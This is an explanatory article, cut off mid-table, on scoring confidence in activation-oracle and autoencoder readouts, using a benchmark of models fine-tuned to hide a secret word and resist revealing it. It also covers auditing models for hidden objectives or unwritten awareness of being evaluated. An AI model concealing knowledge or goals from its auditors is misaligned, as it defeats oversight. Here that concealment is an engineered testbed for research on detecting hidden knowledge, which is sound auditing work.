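# Uncertainty quantification for interpretability readouts: sampling, likelihood, self-report and steering as confidence signals

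## What an activation readout is and why it needs a confidence

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers through many stages, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers study the numbers in between. Some now train a second language model to answer a person's questions about the first model's internal state by describing these numbers in plain words. Each answer is a readout. Auditors hope to use readouts to learn things a model does not write, such as a hidden objective or a suspicion that someone is testing it. But readouts are often wrong, and wrong ones look the same as correct ones. Uncertainty quantification for readouts is the attempt to estimate the probability that each one is correct.

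Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, show two readouts of the same model, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained to hide the word "blue". One readout names the word and the other gets it wrong. When they asked the describing model for its confidence, it answered 100% both times. They also asked it the original question twenty times, with some randomness, and counted how often the most common answer came back. That answer appeared fifteen times (75%) in the correct case and only twice (10%) in the incorrect one. Two examples prove little, but in these two, agreement across repeated answers distinguished the correct readout from the incorrect one, while the model's stated confidence did not.

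### Activations and the tools that describe them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector slightly based on the surrounding tokens. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 640 activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which also encodes much that is hard to decode. The model whose activations the researcher records is called the target model.

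Older tools give a partial view. The logit lens applies the target's output layer to an activation from a middle layer, which lists the tokens the target would favor if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a weighted sum of learned features, which somebody then has to interpret. Both outputs take work to understand, but the lens gives a probability for each token and the autoencoder gives a strength for each feature. A sentence in English is easier to read but has no such number.

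*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposed answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language. Earlier methods such as Patchscopes inserted an activation into an ordinary model that had not been trained on such inputs. *LatentQA* instead fine-tuned a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, explains how to build such a dataset. A control prompt gives the target model a known attribute, such as a persona or goal, and the answer to each question follows from that attribute. A commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. The survey lists as one limitation that the learned mapping from activations to text may not generalize.

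In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues addressed that doubt in *Activation Oracles* by training a language model on a much broader mix of tasks and testing it far from its training data. They called this model an activation oracle. It takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words.

### How an activation oracle produces an answer

In practice, the oracle and the target are built from the same chat model, each with its own adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. The procedure below comes from the benchmark by Torrielli and colleagues.

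The target processes a prompt, and the researcher records its activations at one chosen layer for the last ten tokens. Call them h₁ to h₁₀. The oracle gets a prompt of its own, which opens with the number of the layer, continues with ten placeholder tokens, and ends with the question. The placeholders mean nothing in themselves (Karvonen and colleagues use question marks). They are slots. The oracle runs this prompt through its first two layers, at which point it has its own activation at each slot, r₁ to r₁₀. Then the code changes each of these before the oracle continues:

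r̃ₖ = rₖ + s · ‖rₖ‖ · hₖ / ‖hₖ‖

Here k numbers the slots from 1 to 10. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so hₖ / ‖hₖ‖ is the target's activation rescaled to length one, which leaves only its direction. Multiplying by ‖rₖ‖ gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation at that slot. The number s, 1 by default, is the injection strength, which papers call the steering coefficient. The result r̃ₖ replaces rₖ, and the oracle runs its remaining layers as usual and generates its answer one token at a time.

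For example, suppose rₖ has length 40 and the target's activation hₖ has length 300. The code adds a vector in the direction of hₖ, with length 40 at s = 1 and length 60 at s = 1.5. The length of hₖ doesn't affect the added vector, so any information that length may have held is lost.

Pan and colleagues had replaced the oracle's activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at their chosen layer, the vectors at the slots grew about 100,000-fold during training, compared with 20-fold one layer earlier. Adding a length-matched copy to the activation instead fixed the problem. Other researchers use the same operation for activation steering, where they add a chosen vector to a model to change its behavior, for instance to make it more cautious. An oracle is therefore being steered whenever it answers, so Torrielli and colleagues do not assume that confidence methods developed on ordinary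 language models will work on it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle is trained to predict the tokens just before or after the recorded activations, which needs no human labels. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are questions about a system prompt, the instructions that tell a chat model how to behave. All the activations come from the unmodified base model, so when an auditor later applies the oracle to a copy that someone has fine-tuned to hide something, the activations are of a kind that was not in the oracle's training data.

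Activation oracles work some of the time. On the secret-word task, where the oracle must name a word the target model hides, Karvonen and colleagues report 21% correct answers from an oracle for Google's Gemma-2-9B, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later improved the training data, the choice of layers and the injection method, but report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that their oracles still hallucinate frequently. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released Qwen3 oracles tend to answer safety questions vaguely, and to invent things confidently when pressed for detail.

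The other main source of readouts is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA has a verbalizer, which describes an activation in text without any question from the user, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to represent that it was being evaluated but did not write this. NLAs can also confabulate specific claims that nothing in the source supports. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that descriptions from both oracles and NLAs are hard to trust in practice because they can be incomplete or hallucinated.

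### The secret-word task and the benchmark

Grading a confidence requires knowing which answers are right, and for most questions about a model's internal state nobody does. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to keep secret words that the researchers had chosen, an idea taken from the board game Taboo. They drew 20 words from a list of 1,000 common English nouns and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B for each. In the training conversations, an assistant gives hints and a user guesses wrong or asks for another hint. The secret word never appears in the conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it to give fitting hints. The model also learns not to confirm the word when a user guesses it. Plain requests for the secret never succeeded, and adversarial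 prompts succeeded about 2% of the time.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model has internalized its secret word or only memorized some hints, by asking it for hints about any word it chose. The fine-tuned models hinted at their secret word about as reliably as an ordinary model that had the word in its prompt. The team also mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data, because narrow fine-tuning can leave artificial traces in the activations that make interpretability tools look better than they are.

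Torrielli and colleagues built their benchmark on these models. It covers four oracles. Those for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were released by Karvonen and colleagues, the one for Gemma-3-27B comes from the community, and Torrielli and colleagues trained the one for Qwen3.6-27B. For the two larger models, they also trained forty new targets on the same Taboo conversations, but with only one unrelated chat sample for each secret-word sample, so artificial traces may be somewhat stronger in those targets.

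One sample combines a secret word, a context prompt that goes to the target (such as "Hint me") and a question that goes to the oracle (such as "What is the secret word in this text?"). Combining 20 words, 100 context prompts and 3 questions gives 6,000 samples for each confidence method on each oracle. The oracle gets only the target's activations, not its text.

The oracle's accuracy depends heavily on the layer it reads. On Qwen3.6-27B, it can recover the word between about layer 37 and layer 58 of 64, but does no better than chance before layer 28. For each of three oracles, Torrielli and colleagues used whichever of its three training depths gave the highest accuracy on the task. An auditor with no known secrets to test against could not choose a layer this way.

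The oracle's answer is the first of the 20 secret words to appear in its output. If none appears, the answer is the first word of the output, or an empty string if the output is empty, and it counts as incorrect. On Qwen3.6-27B, 14% of the outputs are empty and so count as errors. The same rule applies to every method and needs no human or model as judge. However, it uses the list of 20 words to extract the answer, even for methods that otherwise don't use the list. That step would be harder in a real audit.

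Without the injection, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so its answers could not depend on the word and no method could be right more than 5% of the time. All four oracles beat this with every method, with accuracies between 17% and 65%.

Torrielli and colleagues chose the task partly for that middling range, because a score can only separate right answers from wrong ones if there are plenty of both. Karvonen and colleagues had used other tests, which are less suitable here. The oracle is almost always correct when the hidden fact is the user's gender, but seldom correct on PersonaQA, which asks for invented biographical facts. A third test, where the target follows an encoded instruction, needs another language model to grade the answers.

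An oracle can sometimes succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text near an activation and answering from that alone. Another advantage of the secret-word task is that this approach fails, because the nearby text never contains the secret. Cywiński and colleagues concede that one can sometimes guess the word from the target's hints, but the benchmark records activations from the prompt, before the target has written any hints.

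The task is still narrow, with a single common word and a question that has exactly one answer. All four oracles follow the training recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. Difficulty varies greatly between words. In the repeated-sampling runs, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right about "blue" in half of its samples, more than for any other word, and about "leaf" in one in twenty. The Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "wave" or "song". Because the 300 samples for each word share one target model, the 6,000 samples are not fully independent. Torrielli and colleagues allow for this by repeating their main comparisons with whole words drawn at random.

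### Whose uncertainty the number measures

A confidence of 75% on a readout is easy to misread, because any of three parties could be the one that is unsure. Calling a model unsure is shorthand for saying that its probability is spread over several answers.

The target that hides "blue" may have almost no uncertainty about its own task and produce hints for blue whenever someone asks. The oracle works from ten vectors taken at one layer. If the word is weakly represented there, the oracle's probability will spread over "secret", "password" and other words that would fit the question, even when the target's own uncertainty is low. A low confidence on the readout then reflects the oracle's uncertainty about the target, not the target's uncertainty about its task. The reverse can also happen, at least in principle. A target split between two answers might represent the conflict so clearly in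 its activations that the oracle's description of it would deserve a high confidence.

The auditor's doubt about the oracle is also distinct from the oracle's uncertainty about its own answer. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a target that may represent various facts about a user without combining them into the prediction that the user is Irish. An oracle practised at guessing demographics could make that inference itself. Its answer might be confident and true of the user but false as a description of the target, and the oracle's probabilities would not reveal the mistake.

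The confidence signals that researchers have tested all start from the oracle's uncertainty, but an auditor wants to know whether a readout is reliable enough to act on. Connecting the two requires testing the oracle on cases with known answers and checking how often it is right at each level of confidence. The results apply to a new case only to the extent that it resembles the tested ones. An oracle with a good record on hidden words, for example, may never have been tested on hidden motives.

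Karvonen and colleagues list reliability and lack of calibration as an important limitation of their oracles. They observe that the oracle, which was not trained to express uncertainty, "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". This is unsurprising, since the training tasks ask for a yes or a no, or for the next few tokens, and don't reward declining to guess. The blog post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* proposes training oracles explicitly for calibration, so that they admit uncertainty. That would help future oracles, but an auditor using the current ones still has to decide whether to flag a model or release it, usually by comparing some score with a threshold.

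Researchers have tried to get such a score from existing oracles in four ways. Likelihood is the probability that the oracle assigns to the answer it wrote, or to each answer on a list if the auditor has one. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated random answers that match the most common one, such as the 75% and 10% in the "blue" example. For a self-report, the researcher asks the oracle how sure it is, then either uses the number or phrase it writes or compares the probabilities it assigns to each fixed label, from "very low" to "very high". For injection sensitivity, the researcher varies the steering by changing s in the formula above and counts how often the answer stays the same.

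## Calibration and discrimination: how a confidence score is graded

Each of these signals attaches a number to an answer. Researchers grade these numbers by checking two properties on answers whose correctness they know. Calibration is the match between a stated confidence and how often answers at that confidence are correct. If a hundred answers each have a calibrated confidence of 80%, about eighty of them are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its numerical values. An auditor needs calibration to estimate the probability that a particular readout is wrong, and discrimination to pick the ten most promising readouts when there is only time to check ten.

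To illustrate the measures, suppose an activation oracle gives ten answers. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have a confidence of 0.3, and one of those is correct. Half of the ten answers are correct.

### Calibration

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with the mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical. A calibrated score has all its points on the diagonal. The ten answers give two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.2). Both lie below the diagonal, so the score is overconfident.

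The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Torrielli and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. In the example, each of the two occupied bins holds half the answers and has a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The formula uses absolute values, so the ECE, unlike the diagram, doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

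A gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy can lead to a large loss. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) works out when a language model should act on its own proposed command to a piece of software. If a correct action gains 1 point and an incorrect one loses 9, the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9) at a confidence of 0.9, so acting is worthwhile only above that level. Someone who acted on the five answers at 0.9 would expect to break even, but because one of the five is wrong, they would gain 4 points and lose 9.

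### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random incorrect one, where a tie counts as half:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (n₊ · n₋)

W is the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, T is the number of ties, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 16 of them (the four correct answers at 0.9 against the four incorrect ones at 0.3), the same score in 8, and the lower score in one. The AUROC is therefore (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

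AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that any transformation that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged. It also notes that no particular AUROC makes a model useful, since the measure ignores how harmful each kind of mistake is.

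A curve of accuracy against coverage better reflects what an auditor does, which is to sort the answers by confidence and keep only the most confident ones. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and accuracy is the share of those that are correct. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the error rate among the kept answers the selective risk. In the example, accuracy is 0.5 at full coverage and 0.8 at half coverage, so keeping only the more confident half lowers the selective risk from 0.5 to 0.2.

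The file order of answers with equal scores could create a false trend, so Torrielli and colleagues put these answers in random order. They also leave out the last 5% of coverage, where too few answers remain for accuracy to be stable.

The area under this curve is a common summary, but it depends on how accurate the answers are before any are rejected. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the prediction rejection ratio, which adjusts for this by dividing the area gained over random rejection by the area a perfect ranking would gain. A perfect ranking rejects every incorrect answer first. For the ten answers, the area is 0.71, compared with 0.50 for random rejection and 0.85 for a perfect ranking, so the ratio is (0.71 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50), or 0.60.

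### Neither property implies the other

Two further measures respond to both properties. Write cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The negative log likelihood (NLL) is the average penalty for the probability that the score gave to what turned out to be true:

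NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) are both proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Lower is better for both. They differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. An incorrect answer at confidence 1 adds only 1 to the Brier sum but makes the NLL infinite, so software caps the confidence just below 1. On the Gemma-2-9B oracle, the written confidence is 100% on almost every answer, but 78% of the answers are incorrect. Torrielli and colleagues report an NLL of 18.0 for this oracle, a value that mostly reflects where the cap is.

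The table applies all four measures to the ten answers, under the original confidences and three alternatives. The answers themselves stay the same.

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.3 for five | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 instead of 0.9, 0.95 instead of 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
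| 0.75 for each correct answer, 0.25 for each incorrect one | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The constant 0.5 has a perfect ECE because half of the answers are correct. Someone who chose by ECE alone would pick it, even though it can't help anyone choose between answers. The inflated confidences in the third row rank the answers exactly as well as the original confidences but are useless as probabilities. The last row separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, yet its ECE is worse than that of the original confidences and of the constant.

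The Brier score ranks the last row best, but it can also hide a calibration problem. Lowering the original confidences from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the ECE to 0 but improve the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.16, because each group would still mix correct and incorrect answers.

Some low ECEs in the benchmark are also nearly uninformative. On the Gemma-2-9B oracle, which is right 22% of the time, the probability of the written answer has an ECE of only 0.04. But its Brier score of 0.16 is barely better than the 0.17 that a constant confidence of 0.22 would get, and its AUROC of 0.67 confirms that it separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly. The same oracle's written confidence is a more extreme case. Rescaling it with labeled answers reduces its ECE from 0.79 to 0.01, but only by turning it into an estimate of overall accuracy, and its AUROC stays at 0.50, no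 better than chance. Torrielli and colleagues therefore always report ECE and AUROC together.

### A single metric for calibration and usefulness

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) proposes EURO, or expected utility renormalized by the oracle, a metric that is harder to score well on by giving every answer the same confidence. The oracle here is an imaginary perfect confidence score, not an activation oracle. EURO measures how good a person's decisions would be if they trusted every answer with a confidence above a threshold τ and rejected the rest.

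The threshold follows from the stakes. Suppose trusting a correct answer rather than rejecting it is worth 1 − τ, and rejecting an incorrect answer rather than trusting it is worth τ. At confidence p, trusting the answer gains p(1− τ) on average and rejecting it gains (1 − p)τ. These are equal when p = τ, so τ is the right threshold for those stakes. EURO then divides the value of the decisions by the value of perfect ones:

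EURO(τ) = [(1 − τ) · A + τ · R] / [(1 − τ) · n₊ + τ · n₋]

A is the number of correct answers the person trusts, and R is the number of incorrect answers they reject. At τ = 0.5 in the example, the person trusts the five answers with confidence 0.9, so A = 4, R = 4 and EURO is 0.8.

Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a single figure, AUC-EURO. The original confidences score 0.83, the constant 0.75, the inflated confidences 0.54, and the perfectly separating ones 0.94. This ranking fits what one would want from a confidence score much better than the ECE ranking does. The inflated confidences do worst because they lead the person to trust everything at most thresholds, a problem AUROC can't detect.

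The difference also matters on real data. Subramani and colleagues tested six language models on three tasks. On one of them, writing function calls for software, the models' own answer probabilities had an AUC-EURO of 0.53. Two standard methods of recalibrating them with labeled examples raised this to 0.78, with a calibration error of 0.02 on a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. But a constant equal to the accuracy on the training examples also scored 0.78, with a calibration error of 0.001, so the recalibrated probabilities offered almost no improvement over a constant.

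ACUTE produces confidences by training a classifier on a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. With activations from the last third of the layers, it reached an AUC-EURO of 0.87 on function calls, although its calibration error was higher, at 0.07. The gain was much smaller for summarizing scientific papers, where the best versions of ACUTE reached 0.78, against 0.77 for recalibration.

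A constant confidence score gets 0.75 on this metric when half of the answers are correct, so the useful range is narrow. An auditor who uses a single threshold should look at EURO at that threshold rather than the average. Comparing confidence scores with this metric also requires that they apply to the same answers, which isn't always true of methods for activation oracles.

### How the choice of bins changes ECE

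The ECE of 0.10 in the example is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. With five answers in each bin, accuracy can only be a multiple of 0.2, so it must differ from the confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 by at least 0.1. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore have an ECE of at least 0.10 on these ten answers.

Small bins inflate ECE in this way, and wide ones can hide errors. If the first five answers had a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the score would be too low for one group and too high for the other. Ten bins would still give an ECE of 0.10, but a single bin would give 0, because the errors cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only reduce the apparent error. In practice, the noise often has the larger effect. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes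 that ECE rises with the number of bins for a fixed amount of data. It estimates that one needs at least 500 samples to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

Ten bins for 6,000 samples is a reasonable choice. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of binned estimates is negligible only if there are far fewer bins than samples. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, which is about 18 for 6,000 samples.

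The position of the bins also matters, especially for scores that take only a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared bins of equal width with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. When models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 and mostly used a few numbers, the two versions of ECE differed by up to 0.037 on the same data. Sampling agreement over twenty answers has the same weakness, because it can only be a multiple of 0.05 and nearly half of those multiples lie exactly on a boundary between two of the ten bins.

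ECE depends on how the scores are binned, so differences of a few hundredths shouldn't decide which signal is better calibrated. On Qwen3-8B, Torrielli and colleagues report an ECE of 0.057 for sampling agreement and 0.078 for forced choice, in which the oracle scores every word on a list of candidates and the highest-scoring word becomes the answer. Another way of binning might reverse that order. The written confidence has an ECE of 0.58, and no choice of bins would bring it close to the other two.

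### AUROC when methods give different answers

AUROC measures how well a method's confidence scores separate its own correct answers from its incorrect ones, so two methods that give different answers have different sets to separate. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, conclude that one can't directly compare such AUROCs between models. In an extreme case, a method that gets one answer in ten right and gives that answer its highest score has an AUROC of 1, but a method that gets nine in ten right with an AUROC of 0.8 would usually be more useful.

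In the benchmark, the problem mainly affects forced choice. The probability of the written answer, the written confidence, and the scoring of fixed labels from "very low" to "very high" are all confidence scores for a single free-text answer. Their accuracies are almost identical on each oracle, so comparing their AUROCs is close to fair. Forced choice can select a different answer, and on Qwen3-8B it is correct on 65% of samples, against 41% for free text, so at least 1,390 of the 6,000 samples change from incorrect to correct.

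The distortion does not always favor the less accurate method. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found a correlation of 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC across 523 image classifiers. The classifier with the highest AUROC ranked fourth in accuracy.

Traub and colleagues propose a measure that includes accuracy explicitly. It is the average share of all answers that are both incorrect and accepted, taken over every level of coverage. With a for accuracy, it equals

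(1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

and lower is better. The first term measures the quality of the ranking and the second depends on accuracy alone. Applied to the benchmark's figures for Qwen3.6-27B, the formula gives 0.12 for forced choice and 0.33 for sampling agreement. Only about 0.01 of that difference comes from the first term. Forced choice is clearly the better method when a list of candidates exists, but mostly because it gives better answers. Its higher AUROC alone doesn't show how much better its confidence is.

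### Twenty words behind 6,000 samples

The benchmark's error bars look very small, at around 0.005 for most ECEs and AUROCs. Torrielli and colleagues computed them by bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly redraws the samples at random with replacement and measures how much the result varies. (The benchmark also uses the name "bootstrap" for sampling agreement, which is different.) The resampling treats the 6,000 samples as independent, although they come in groups of 300 that share a secret word.

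With sampling agreement, the Qwen3-8B oracle finds "moon" in 83% of samples, "book" in 34%, and "rock" in 12%. A word's difficulty can vary between oracles. "Rock" is the hardest word for the Qwen3-8B oracle but the second easiest for the Gemma-3-27B oracle, which finds it in 59% of samples.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes how ignoring this kind of grouping makes the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the shared passages. Survey statisticians call the ratio of the true variance to the variance calculated as if samples were independent the design effect. *GYROval* (2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of samples per group and ρ is the correlation between samples in the same group.

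The spread of accuracy between words on Qwen3-8B implies a ρ of about 0.18 and therefore a design effect of about 54. For estimating the oracle's average accuracy, the 6,000 samples are equivalent to about 110 independent ones. The standard error is 0.046, not the 0.006 expected for independent samples, so the measured accuracy of 40% has a margin of about nine points either way instead of about one. Even this margin may be too small, since *GYROval* reports that corrections for grouping tend to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

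ECE is especially sensitive to the choice of words. When Torrielli and colleagues cut their set of twenty words to "snow" and "ship", which are fairly easy for the Qwen3-8B oracle, the ECE of sampling agreement rose from 0.06 to 0.21, while its AUROC only went from 0.80 to 0.83. A confidence score can be calibrated over a whole set of words and still be far too low on the easy ones and far too high on the hard ones.

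Comparisons between methods are more robust than the individual figures because every method is tested on the same easy and hard words. To check these comparisons, Torrielli and colleagues redrew whole words, keeping all 300 samples of each word together. They then redrew the words, context prompts and questions to the oracle at the same time, since every word shares the same prompts and questions.

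The second scheme extends the method in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007), which is for data arranged in rows and columns, such as viewers' ratings of films. No resampling method gives exactly the right variance for such data. Owen shows that redrawing individual entries can give a badly wrong variance, while redrawing rows and columns separately slightly overstates it. If the rows are the 20 words and the columns are the 300 combinations of prompt and question, the variation between words should count 300 times as much as it does when individual entries are redrawn, and Owen's method counts it 302 times as much.

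Each scheme used 1,000 resamples. On all four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues checked whether seven orderings held:

- Forced choice has a higher AUROC than both answer probability and sampling agreement.
- Answer probability, sampling agreement and label scoring each have a higher AUROC than written confidence.
- Sampling agreement and forced choice each have a lower ECE than written confidence.

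Every ordering held in at least 99.8% of resamples that redrew only the words. In resamples that redrew words, prompts and questions together, the lowest share was 98.0%, for label scoring against written confidence on Gemma-2-9B. So the choice of these twenty words is very unlikely to explain why forced choice ranks answers best or why written confidence does so badly. Resampling can't show whether the orderings would hold for other kinds of secrets, such as a hidden goal.

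The list does not compare answer probability with sampling agreement, the two methods an auditor can choose between without a list of candidates. Their order differs across the four oracles, although Torrielli and colleagues write that the methods come in the same order on all four. With sampling agreement at its default setting, answer probability has the higher AUROC on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B but the lower one on Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

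## Likelihood: the probability of the written answer and of each candidate answer

An activation oracle writes its reply one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score without querying the oracle again. But the probability of a text is not the probability that it is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which tests such scores on mathematics questions, explains that estimating the probability of correctness requires choosing which tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities.

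### The probability of the written answer

Torrielli and colleagues count only the tokens of the answer word and multiply their probabilities. The result is the answer probability:

answer probability = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here t runs over the tokens of the answer word. Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, including the oracle's prompt, the injected activations and whatever the oracle has already written. Papers often report the logarithm of the product, called the log-probability. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

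The answer can be anywhere in the reply, so the code first records which characters each token covers. If the oracle writes "The secret word is snow", the code searches the reply for "snow" as a whole word ("snowman" would not count) and selects the tokens that overlap the match. If the word consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the answer probability is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the reply is empty, the code uses the probability of the first generated token instead.

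A simpler version skips the search and uses the reply's first few tokens, as many as are in the answer word. It does about as well, with an AUROC of 0.824 on Qwen3-8B against 0.840 with the search. On the two Gemma oracles, all the results are the same with or without the search, which suggests that those oracles nearly always start with the answer.

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers lower scores, because the product depends on the number of tokens as well as on their probabilities (*Probability is Not Enough*, 2026). Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of only 0.35. This matters little for a secret word, which is a short common noun, but a full sentence about a model's motives would get a low score because of its length alone. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean, which would be 0.9 for the ten tokens. This makes long and short answers comparable,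 but the result is no longer the probability of any text.

Even for a one-word answer, the answer probability tends to be too low, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose an oracle has a 30% chance of replying "blue", a 20% chance of replying "Blue", and a 20% chance of writing a sentence that names the color. It would name blue 70% of the time, but the answer probability of "blue" is only 0.30. Torrielli and colleagues expected the answer probability to be too low for this reason.

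A longer reply can have the opposite effect. If the oracle has already written "The secret word is the color", then "blue" might have a probability of 0.9. The score counts only the answer word, so it would be high even if the opening was unlikely. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* similarly warns that answer tokens can be very probable after a mistaken chain of reasoning.

### Uneven calibration across the four oracles

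The benchmark gives these results for the answer probability:

| Oracle | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.131 | 0.835 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.037 | 0.666 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.151 | 0.905 |

On three of the oracles, the score ranks answers well. Its calibration varies much more, and differences in accuracy do not explain why. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B are right about equally often, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of more than three.

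The score is too low on both Qwen oracles, as expected from the argument about wordings. If it is too low in every bin on Qwen3-8B, it averages about 0.16 there, although 41% of the answers are correct. The same argument should apply to the Gemma oracles, but the error on Gemma-2-9B is small. That could be luck, since the score there is barely more informative than a constant.

In ordinary language models, the average probability of an answer can change greatly with the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text when they measured the answer's probability (a geometric mean over its tokens). The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a stated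 probability. It was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the full prompt.

The ranking also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the gain appeared once the prompt included an instruction to give only a short guess. A plain question leaves the form of the answer open, so the probability of a particular string partly reflects how likely the model is to phrase its answer that way.

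An activation oracle's answer probability comes from the same kind of calculation that Kim and Kang studied, so it could be just as sensitive to the prompt, although they did not study oracles. That sensitivity would explain why the probability is well calibrated on one oracle and poorly calibrated on another. To read it as the probability that an answer is right, an auditor would need labeled examples from the same oracle, with the same style of question.

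### Forced choice

If the auditor can list the possible answers, the oracle doesn't have to write anything. In forced choice, the code puts each candidate in turn in the place of the answer and computes the probability of its tokens, with the target's activations injected as usual. It then divides each probability by the total for the list:

confidence in candidate i = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The candidate with the highest value becomes the answer, and that value is its confidence.

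Consider an invented case with three candidates, "blue", "ship" and "rock". When asked for the secret word, the oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.40, "blue" 0.06, and "ship" and "rock" 0.01 each. The remaining 0.52 is spread over other replies. In free text, the oracle writes "secret", which is wrong. Under forced choice, only the three candidates count. Their probabilities add up to 0.08, so "blue" gets 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75 and the other two get 0.125 each.

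On the benchmark, with its list of 20 words, forced choice is more accurate than free text on every oracle:

| Oracle | Free-text accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy | Forced-choice ECE | Forced-choice AUROC |
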